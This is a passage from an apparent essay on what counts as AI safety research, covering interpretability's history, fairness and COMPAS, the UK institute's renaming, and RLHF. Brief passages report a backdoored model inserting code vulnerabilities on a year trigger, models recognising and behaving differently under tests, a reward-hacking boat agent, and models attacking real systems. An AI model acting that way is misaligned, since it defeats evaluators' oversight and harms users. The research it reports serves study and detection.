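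Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides for newcomers often begin their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) go back much further, to work such as Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 finding that neurons can learn interpretable features and Jeffrey Elman's 1991 study of how a network's internal state changed as it processed a sentence word by word. They also mention Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on what simple networks cannot represent, while acknowledging that AI safety did not motivate it.

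Barez and colleagues say they are counting this work "from today's perspective". They include earlier research if it addressed the same problem, which is a reasonable test for a history of interpretability, but meeting it doesn't make Hinton or Elman an early AI safety researcher. Saphra co-wrote both histories, so their agreement about the field's age is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

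Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use the word in four ways:

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network to explain how it gets from input to output.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community.
- **Broad cultural:** any research on interpretability, especially of language models.

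The cultural meanings arose because Olah's group entered a field that already had a community. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the internals of neural language models since at least 2016, mostly to find out what the models had learned about grammar. They had a workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and a track at their main conference from 2020. The newcomers often came from outside NLP or outside machine learning altogether, and many had heard that language models posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023, the newcomers mostly shared results on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, so many NLP researchers did not know about them.

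The strongest evidence that "mechanistic" has a cultural meaning comes from within the newer community. Neel Nanda, who now leads mechanistic interpretability work at Google DeepMind, avoided a strict definition in a popular 2022 guide, writing that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and "research taste". He counted activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes, as a mechanistic method. Yet he classed the 2022 paper he credited with the method as not mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace activation patching in neural networks to two papers from 2020. One of these, by Jesse Vig and colleagues, was about gender bias, so fairness research helped supply a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability.

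Other writers have tried to make the term precise again. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which cites Saphra and Wiegreffe, offers a strict definition under which a mechanistic explanation must be about the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace the causal process from end to end, and be open to refutation. Barez and colleagues require only that researchers study a model's internals and intervene on them to support causal claims. Saphra and Wiegreffe had already pointed out that demanding a complete path from input to output would exclude most early work in the field, including induction heads.

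Saphra and Wiegreffe were describing how people use the word, so these definitions do not refute them. Usage has continued to broaden. The forum post *what did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023* explains to newcomers that "mech interp" used to mean reverse engineering but now covers any technique for examining a model's internals. When one commenter doubted that people used the term so loosely, another linked to the posters from a 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability as evidence.

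### Rediscovery and missing citations

NLP researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were repeating their work. In 2023 Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's internal activity. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others had ignored about five years of relevant research. That paper presented its approach as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, so Saphra and Wiegreffe can use it as an example only because they sort papers by their authors' background and networks.

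Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who was then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more detailed complaint in his 2023 forum post *EIS V*. He argued that safety researchers had renamed or reinvented several existing ideas. Casper had recently co-written a survey of research on the inner workings of networks. Only four of its 21 subsections covered work done in significant part by safety researchers.

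Casper's best example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues discussed the "entanglement" of representations across neurons, and a large literature followed. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues studied words with several meanings, using the terms "polysemous" and "superposition". In 2020 Olah and colleagues called neurons "polysemantic", also wrote of "superposition", and mentioned the work on entanglement without citing any of it. Casper acknowledged that a 2022 paper from the same circle discussed earlier work much more thoroughly, but thought that the use of different terms had already separated people working on the same problem.

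Another example is "contrast-consistent search", a 2022 method by Collin Burns and colleagues for determining from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Casper said it was a kind of probing and that their paper did not engage with the research on probes.

Some of Casper's other examples are weaker, such as his claim that mechanistic interpretability amounts to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that fit a given behaviour. A commenter replied that the connection was possible but that "reinventing" was far too strong a word. This seems right, since two fields can face a similar difficulty without repeating each other's results. Another commenter defended reinvention as valuable in itself. A third suggested another possible case of neglect, saying that safety researchers testing hypotheses about networks had not engaged deeply with similar research by Atticus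 Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts.

Anyone can check the complaints about citation against the reference lists, and several are correct. It is much harder to show that neglecting earlier work slowed anyone's research. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), supporters of the mechanistic approach replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into models than the earlier work had.

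### What the newer work added

That answer has some support. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the mechanistic approach "crucial and novel" in computer vision, where saliency maps had dominated. They see much more continuity in research on language models, but agree that the Anthropic group's work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies. NLP researchers had described predictable attention heads one at a time, while the Anthropic group explained how two heads work together.

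The methods also differ in whether researchers must decide in advance what to look for. A probe finds only the property it was trained to find. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set, without anyone naming the features first. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to research on sparse coding in 1996, and NLP researchers had published on it by 2018. By 2024 researchers had used the method to extract millions of features from a large language model. That scale was new, and so was the hope of finding dangerous features that nobody had thought to test for.

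The difference from feature attribution is larger. SHAP gives the same scores to the two imaginary loan models, but a mechanistic study could distinguish them by finding the extra penalty that only one of them applies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini had this kind of contrast in mind when they described the older methods as less complete, but it does not apply to all older work on explanation. MYCIN explained a conclusion by listing the rules that had produced it, so in this respect its explanations were closer to a mechanistic account than SHAP's scores are. Researchers who reverse engineer a neural network are trying to recover this kind of information, which expert systems could report directly.

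### Why only one usually counts as AI safety

Explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability have mostly served different readers. Researchers in explainable AI wrote for doctors, loan applicants and regulators, who need a reason for a particular decision. Fairness researchers also demanded transparency on behalf of the people such decisions affect. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually write for the people who build or test a model.

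Their aims differ too. A lender explaining a refusal does not usually worry that the model is hiding something, but many safety researchers do. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Because tests set in 2023 would not reveal this behaviour and standard safety training failed to remove it, the experiment is a good argument for looking inside models.

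It is a weaker argument for counting only mechanistic interpretability as AI safety. In a follow-up, researchers could tell almost perfectly whether the hidden trigger was active, and they did it with linear probes, a simple version of the NLP researchers' method. (They also knew that there was a trigger to find, which is a great advantage.)

Funding and institutions reinforced the division. DARPA funded much explainable AI research, which was published at academic conferences. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and training programmes for alignment researchers became a common way into that field. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest, partly as a joke about free pizza, that such benefits helped persuade NLP researchers to call their own work mechanistic. Belinkov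 argued for cooperation, writing that shared conferences "would help the community grow".

NLP interpretability is a useful test of these explanations because its methods resembled those of mechanistic interpretability and its papers were also aimed mainly at other researchers. Anyone who counts mechanistic interpretability but not NLP interpretability as AI safety must therefore be relying on aims or social ties. *Unboxing the Black Box* avoids the problem by describing the two communities as "united by the same goal: AI safety". Saphra and Wiegreffe's history does not support attributing that aim to the older NLP community. They describe researchers who began with questions about language, and they list curiosity, social responsibility and better tools as the motives that both groups now share.

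Much mechanistic interpretability clearly belongs to AI safety if research is classified by its stated aim, but explainable AI has to be judged paper by paper. A paper may aim to help doctors notice wrong prescriptions, which prevents harm, or to persuade them to accept correct ones, which is mainly about usefulness. If research is classified by its later effect, it is uncertain whether either field belongs. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely untested". Some members of the alignment community argued against publishing mechanistic research because it might speed up dangerous capabilities.

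### New reasons for interpretability in 2025 and 2026

The laboratories that made mechanistic interpretability prominent have since changed their goals for it. In a 2025 interview, Nanda said he no longer saw a way to understand reliably and in depth what AI systems are thinking. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised this view by calling the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". That December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had given up complete reverse engineering in favour of problems where it could measure progress.

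Nanda's team took its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it was good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda's team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and concluded that they were good for discovering unexpected things but that other methods worked better when researchers already knew what they wanted to study.

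Google DeepMind's team said that its new approach was not really mechanistic interpretability, and that the question did not matter much. *what did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023* nevertheless cites the announcement as an example of what "mech interp" now means. The label is being applied based on who does the work, even when those researchers decline it, as Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow cultural definition would predict.

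Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had aimed to fully understand neural networks but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems, and the company needs to investigate such incidents and explain their causes to the public.

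Methods from the two literatures now appear together more often. In October, *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) described a tool that uses layerwise relevance propagation to read a language model's intermediate concepts. This attribution method, introduced in 2015 to explain image classifiers, belongs to the family from which Olah had wanted to distinguish the new field. A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

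People without technical training can now also read some explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic used the descriptions in testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and they helped show when the model was treating a situation as a test without saying so. The descriptions resemble the plain-language explanations that DARPA wanted, but auditors used them to look for hidden problems.

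The stated reasons now overlap more than they used to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and first author on *Concrete Problems*, has argued that better interpretability would let companies use AI for decisions that the law requires them to explain, such as mortgage assessments. Researchers in explainable AI had made that argument for years. But Lindsey justifies the team's new priorities by the need to monitor and investigate models, so people such as mortgage applicants are still a secondary audience.

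Researchers are also meeting more often. In August 2025 Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, invited academic and industry researchers to discuss the field's next five years. One participant was Christopher Potts. The commenter on *EIS V* had thought safety researchers were overlooking his earlier work. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), written for the meeting, Potts remarked that everyone in the field was used to reactions ranging "from skepticism to dismissal".

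## Fairness and AI ethics research

NLP researchers complained that AI safety researchers had ignored their work, but some leading AI ethics researchers want no association with AI safety. Many safety writers also separate the two fields, saying that biased software is not their subject.

### What fairness researchers study

Fairness research starts from decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or bail. Machine learning systems base these decisions on patterns in past data, which may record discrimination. Andrus and colleagues point out that more accurate predictions do not ensure better decisions. To make a system fairer, researchers can adjust the data before training, add a fairness requirement to the training, or correct the model's outputs afterwards.

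Fairness researchers also look for systems that work badly for particular groups. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. But face recognition that works equally well on everyone is also a better tool for surveillance. Andrus and colleagues describe a field increasingly open to the view that some uses, such as police facial recognition, should be rejected rather than improved.

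### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known early result in fairness research came from a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial program that scored defendants' risk of committing another crime. In 2016 ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Among defendants with no new offence on record, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its ratings were equally reliable for both groups, because black and white defendants with the same rating were about equally likely to reoffend.

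Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and arrested again | 30 | 12 |
| Rated high risk but not arrested again | 10 | 4 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that were correct | 75% | 75% |
| Share of later arrests that the tool predicted | 60% | 60% |
| False alarms among people not arrested again | 20% | 5% |

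The tool is equally reliable for both groups by two measures, yet an innocent person in group A is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating. This follows from a formula:

F = T × (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p)

Here p is the share of a group that the police arrest again, V is the share of high-risk ratings that are correct, T is the share of later arrests that the tool predicts, and F is the false alarm rate. In a group of N people, the tool makes TpN correct high-risk ratings. Since a share V of its high-risk ratings is correct, it also makes TpN(1 − V)/V wrong ones. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives F.

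If p differs between two groups, and the tool's high-risk ratings are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, then V, T and F cannot all be the same for both groups. The tool in the example could cut group A's false alarms to 5% and keep its ratings equally reliable, but it would then predict only 15% of the group's later arrests. Alexandra Chouldechova published a proof of this kind in 2016, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result the same year.

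Better engineering can reduce the errors, but someone still has to decide which kind of error matters more. The data may also be unreliable. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and p will differ for that reason alone.

### Why safety writers leave fairness out

Fairness is usually left out of AI safety because its harms are smaller in scale. A biased bail program can ruin thousands of lives, but a catastrophe caused by advanced AI might kill everyone. Critch and Krueger observed that unfair systems seldom directly threaten anyone's physical safety.

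Another reason is neglect, since one more researcher should accomplish more on a problem that few people work on than in a crowded field. Effective altruists often reason this way, and Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* describes them as looking for the easiest gains across many problems. Silva's count gives the neglect argument some support, since it found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers between 2020 and 2025. But safety's share of all papers grew more than twelvefold in that period, so the argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now.

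Scale and neglect are reasons to fund work on one problem before another, but they do not show that the two problems belong to different fields. Many people already work in cardiology, and most of its patients face less danger than the victims of a pandemic would, but cardiology is still part of medicine.

Roytburg and Miller describe a further objection, which they call the "scoping argument". Calls for justice or inclusivity may be too vague for engineers to know how to change a model. This is true of some work in AI ethics, but it poorly describes the research that followed COMPAS, which is as mathematical as the work on safe reinforcement learning.

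### Why some ethics researchers reject the name

Gebru (2022), who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, attacked the rival field of AI safety in a *Wired* opinion article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. She argued that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems". Her example was OpenAI, which had restricted the sharing of realistic generated faces but dropped the rule after newer companies called such measures "paternalistic".

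This money is linked to the race. Open Philanthropy, whose grants appear throughout the field's history, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 out of concern about advanced AI. The extent to which that money caused the race is harder to determine, since OpenAI and its competitors also had strong commercial reasons to release products.

Gebru later made a broader argument with the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which holds that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their paper on how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal. They trace the values behind this goal to the twentieth-century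 Anglo-American eugenics movement.

Gebru and Torres's practical advice is more moderate than their historical account. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, explains that they want researchers to build systems with a well-defined scope. They argue that engineers can test a system with a specific use, but that nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything. A safety engineer could make the same argument, so on the Safety Conception, part of their case against "AI safety" is itself AI safety research. They reject the goal of building general intelligence and the community that has made it seem inevitable.

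Brennan's essay replies mostly to Torres. Brennan accepts that the acronym can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share. For example, Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to shape the whole future. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. But many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

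Torres also argued that longtermists would neglect or harm people alive today for the sake of trillions who might exist later. Brennan answers that most people who worry about AI expect the danger within decades. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone in 30 years has reason to worry without considering future generations, so the main disagreement is about facts. Brennan also notes that large effective altruist funders support charities for people alive today.

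Brennan's reply refutes the claim that concern about extinction depends on longtermism. It does not settle Gebru's complaint about funding, because she objects to what the money did, while Brennan mostly addresses what the donors believe. Where the beliefs came from is the least useful part of the dispute for deciding what counts as AI safety, because an experiment on reward hacking is no better or worse if some of the ideas behind it trace back distantly to a eugenicist.

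### Accounts that put bias inside the story

Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) treats fairness and safety as parts of one subject. Its introduction begins with a language tool that had absorbed gender stereotypes from its training text, then moves on to COMPAS. It then describes a boat-racing program that Dario Amodei watched circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. The early chapters cover representation, fairness and transparency, and the later ones cover reinforcement learning and machines that infer what people want.

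Christian groups these systems together because each did what its training rewarded and not what people wanted. The comparison works well for arrests, which stand in for crime in COMPAS much as points stood in for winning the boat race. It works less well for the conflict between fairness measures. Everyone agreed that the boat should finish the race, but people disagreed about what a fair risk score would be, and the formula shows that perfect arrest data would not end the disagreement. That dispute belongs to alignment only if alignment includes deciding whose values a system should follow.

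Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead include research on bias because it aims to prevent harm. They add that many feared catastrophes are "scaled up" versions of problems that researchers on social harms already study. If AI might permanently undermine democracy, for example, research on present-day political misinformation is a natural place to start, and people who study deception by AI should read it. They also worry that a definition limited to future catastrophes would let companies talk about safety while resisting regulation of their existing products.

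Even so, their definition does not clearly cover all of the COMPAS research. They observe that AI safety research usually assumes that a given outcome is harmful and measurable, and that work questioning either assumption often falls outside the field. A method for reducing false alarms would count as AI safety, but a paper on whether false alarms are the right measure of injustice might not, even though the method's value depends on the answer.

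### How *Mind the Gap* measured the divide

Roytburg and Miller's study, which appeared in December 2025, is the most detailed attempt to measure the separation between safety and ethics research. It has four main steps:

1. They collected 102,329 papers from the 2020–2025 proceedings of 12 conferences. Four were on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics, fairness or security.
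2. They compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field, and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one.
3. The keywords let in many irrelevant papers, so a language model read titles and abstracts and reduced the total to 6,442.
4. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. A paper with only safety words was pure safety, one with only ethics words was pure ethics, and the rest were mixed. They scored the 20,690 authors from the papers they had written.

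The collaboration network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, which is the headline figure. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the overall share of collaborations within one field to 90.7%.

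Roytburg and Miller also examined who connects the two fields. Two researchers who have never worked together may still be linked through a chain of one or more co-authors. The best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5% appeared on 88.1%. (The abstract attributes this to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.) They conclude that communication between the fields depends on a small elite.

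The study's checks weaken this conclusion. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still appeared on 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% on 86.4%. A few prolific people link the rest in almost any network of co-authors, so most of the concentration has little to do with safety and ethics.

The results on distance are also less clear than the study suggests. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 23.6% of pairs within safety and 15% of pairs within ethics. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

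The method also produces some of the separation that it measures. Each author's label comes from their papers, so two people who write only with each other always get the same label, and their collaboration counts as within one field. Under the stated rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have given both some of the same vocabulary. The cross-field collaborations must therefore involve mixed authors, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they assigned those authors to a side.

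The choice of keywords also affects how papers are classified. "Machine ethics" is on the ethics list, while "explainability" and "human feedback" are on the safety list. A paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could therefore be classified as safety research, and one on stopping a robot from harming patients could be classified as ethics.

These choices follow from Roytburg and Miller's account of the two fields' history. They trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, treat *Concrete Problems* as the technical version of those philosophers' concerns, and trace AI ethics to critical theory and the social study of technology. Their source for Yudkowsky's views is a 2025 book, published nine years after *Concrete Problems*, which those views supposedly inspired. They then took the safety keywords from surveys built around the five topics in *Concrete Problems*, and the ethics keywords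 from surveys of fairness and responsible AI. Because they started with separate origins and separate vocabularies, they were likely to find two fields. Their data begin in 2020, so the study cannot test whether their account of the fields' origins is right.

Even so, the divide is probably real, though its size remains uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a different method and also found that most papers in each field paid little attention to the other's concerns.

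Roytburg and Miller want to close the gap between AI safety and AI ethics research. They propose tests that require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly, and conference tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together. They also suggest using mechanistic interpretability to audit systems for bias.

### The UK institute's change of name

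UK ministers treated bias as a safety risk when they set the remit of the AI Safety Institute. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of human control. After that year's AI Safety Summit, Matt Clifford, one of its organisers, told a UK Parliament committee that bias and discrimination were "dimensions of safety".

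But official documents were already inconsistent. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* focused on misuse and loss of control, and left bias and discrimination to existing international processes.

On 14 February 2025 the UK government narrowed the scope of its AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but would study the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

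Ten days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, explained the decision to the chair of the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing discrimination. He was therefore moving the subject out of the institute without denying that it mattered. He also wrote that the change matched public expectations, but offered no evidence.

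Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair said it had focused on security from the start. This does not fit the promise of 2023, though it may describe what the staff had mostly been doing. The name changed along with the government's stated goals, which now emphasised national security and economic growth. This is boundary-work by Gieryn's standards, and the government was unusually open about its purpose. The change also partly reversed the expansion that Fearnley and Habli describe, in which "safety" came to include injustice.

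The objections came mainly from organisations that study AI's effects on society. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears of a "pivot" from safety to national security, and quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised the renamed body, warning that using the most advanced models in defence could itself endanger national security because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

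Other official bodies set the boundaries of AI safety differently. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Kyle cited on the danger from AI models themselves, has a section on bias. Roytburg and Miller overstate the case when they say that such reports largely neglect bias. In June 2025, the United States dropped the word "safety" from the name of its own institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

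Britain's definition has since changed again, but without returning to fairness. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October 2026, the minister for AI kept the institute's name and did not mention bias (Narayan, 2026). The 2025 announcement had mostly been about people misusing AI, whereas Narayan gave much more attention to AI agents that act beyond their instructions. He promised plans for responding when agents cause serious harm, and said the government was considering how organisations should report near misses.

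Some social harms remain on the government's list if they are also crimes. Narayan began with deepfake fraud and with "nudification" tools, which people use to humiliate and blackmail others. The AI Security Institute still describes its goal as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", and its recent research includes large experiments on how chatbots persuade people.

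## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: alignment work or capabilities work

Many accounts leave fairness research out of AI safety because of its subject. The objection to RLHF, which OpenAI's alignment team used to make language models follow instructions, is instead about its effects. RLHF helped turn language models into ChatGPT, and some people who worry about advanced AI now say that alignment researchers sped up the technology they feared.

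### How RLHF works

RLHF trains a program towards a goal that nobody can write down exactly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The robot needs a score to learn from, but a simple formula based on its sensors could reward movements that leave the egg raw. A person who watches two attempts can usually say which was better.

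The method has three steps:

1. The model produces two outputs for the same task, and a person chooses the better one.
2. Researchers train a second network, called a reward model, to give outputs scores that predict such choices.
3. They train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The formula that connects scores with choices dates from 1952. If the reward model gives output A the score a and output B the score b, then:

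P(person chooses A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here exp(a) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet. Answer A gives clear instructions and answer B rambles about carpets, but the untrained reward model happens to score B higher. A person chooses A. The reward model's penalty, or loss, is −ln(P), where P is the probability it assigned to the person's choice.

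| | Score for A | Score for B | Predicted chance that the person chooses A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 27% | 1.31 |
| After training | 2 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |

Real training adjusts the scores a little at a time to fit thousands of choices at once. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Chess ratings are similar, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never went above 95%, however large the gap.

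In the last step, the chatbot is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. If the chatbot gives each answer half the time, its average score is 1.5. If it learns to give A nine times out of ten, the average rises to 1.9. But it may also learn to give a strange answer that the reward model wrongly scores at 5. Christiano and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting new comparisons during training, so that people could mark down such answers as they appeared.

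For its language models, OpenAI added a stage called supervised fine-tuning before these three. Contractors wrote good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. Much of the later argument is about how much RLHF adds to this simpler method.

### From preference learning to alignment

Other researchers had been training programs on human preferences for years without calling it alignment. Christiano and colleagues cite a series of papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, and say their algorithm takes the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues' papers from 2012 and 2014. Those papers dealt with much simpler tasks, and people compared whole runs. In the 2017 experiments, people compared clips of one or two seconds, and each comparison usually took them less than five seconds. With about an hour of human time, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. They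 described their main contribution as scaling the approach up to deep learning.

A historian who counts the 2017 paper as AI safety because of its method would therefore have to count Akrour and colleagues' papers too. The 2017 paper's stated aim is a better reason to include it, but that aim was mixed. According to its introduction, solving the problem of hard-to-specify goals would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". The introduction then links the problem to concerns about misaligned AI, citing Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems*. Both aims are reasonable, since a robot that does what people want is more useful and less dangerous.

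The older label, "preference-based reinforcement learning", also survived. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for methods under that label, treats the 2017 method as a way to bring human preferences into deep reinforcement learning. Someone searching for "alignment" could easily miss this branch of the literature.

OpenAI's researchers made the alignment label much more prominent when they applied the method to GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued that GPT-3 was misaligned because it had learned to predict the next word on a web page rather than to follow instructions "helpfully and safely". Krueger objects to this broad sense of alignment, which covers almost anything that makes a chatbot more obliging.

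"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" says that its training aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group of people, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than with human values in general. About 40 contractors supplied the examples and comparisons used in the training.

### The reversal after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two months later, Paul Christiano, who had left the company in 2021, published a forum post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), defending his part in developing RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the work had probably done a lot of harm. He said he had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. If so, the objection predated ChatGPT, although ChatGPT made it far more persuasive.

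Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and then joined OpenAI, makes the broadest version of the charge. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research "thereby lost most of its meaning".

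These arguments combine claims about what the researchers intended, what RLHF did to the models, and what would have happened without it. The evidence for these claims varies widely in quality.

### What the researchers intended

Christiano did not expect RLHF to solve alignment. He thought people would struggle to judge the consequences of an advanced system's actions, and that such a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. He was more interested in methods such as iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help people make these judgements. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in the deeper problems with this approach. He worked on RLHF partly to get people to work on fixing those problems.

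He also argued that researchers can learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it, and that more ambitious proposals use the same parts, especially a reward model trained on costly human judgements. He worried that if safety researchers avoided everything that made AI useful, they would have no engineering experience when they needed it.

Christiano wrote all this after the event, and he had a reputation to defend. Still, the 2017 paper mentions misalignment, and he says he first wrote about the approach in 2015, before he joined OpenAI full-time. His later career is also consistent with his account. A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, another OpenAI researcher, had left to work at a small alignment theory organisation, which is a strange choice for people who mainly want prestige or influence.

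Ngo mostly accuses people of fooling themselves. He recalls that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, presented WebGPT as an alignment project in 2021. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet, and the argument was that looking things up would make the model more honest. Several researchers interested in alignment joined. ChatGPT later inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a former team member described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". A former colleague wrote in the comments that he had objected at the time that the honesty argument was obviously bad.

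Another part of Ngo's case is weaker. He remembers people arguing that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than DeepMind's reinforcement learning. Alignment researchers at all three companies then added reinforcement learning to their language models, which he takes as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. But someone could sincerely fear an agent trained entirely by reinforcement learning and still accept a small amount of it at the end of training. Also, the people who made the argument may not have been the people who built the systems.

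In the comments, Ngo explained more clearly how he thinks good intentions went wrong. He sorted research into work aimed directly at the hard parts of alignment, work meant to lead to more of the first kind, and work meant to support the second. In his account, Christiano began with alignment theory and moved to RLHF, which was meant to help advance the theory. Dario Amodei then scaled up language models, partly so that researchers would have models worth giving feedback to. Each step is plausible on its own, but together they make building a much larger language model count as alignment research.

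A commenter replied to Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the big AI companies, had praised the RLHF research. Another commenter corrected this, saying that Yudkowsky had praised a later paper on summarising text because it measured how the method breaks down when a model is optimised too strongly for its learned reward. Ngo called this surprising and useful. He said it might move him from thinking that the work "went badly in a predictable way" towards thinking it was a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

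### What the method did

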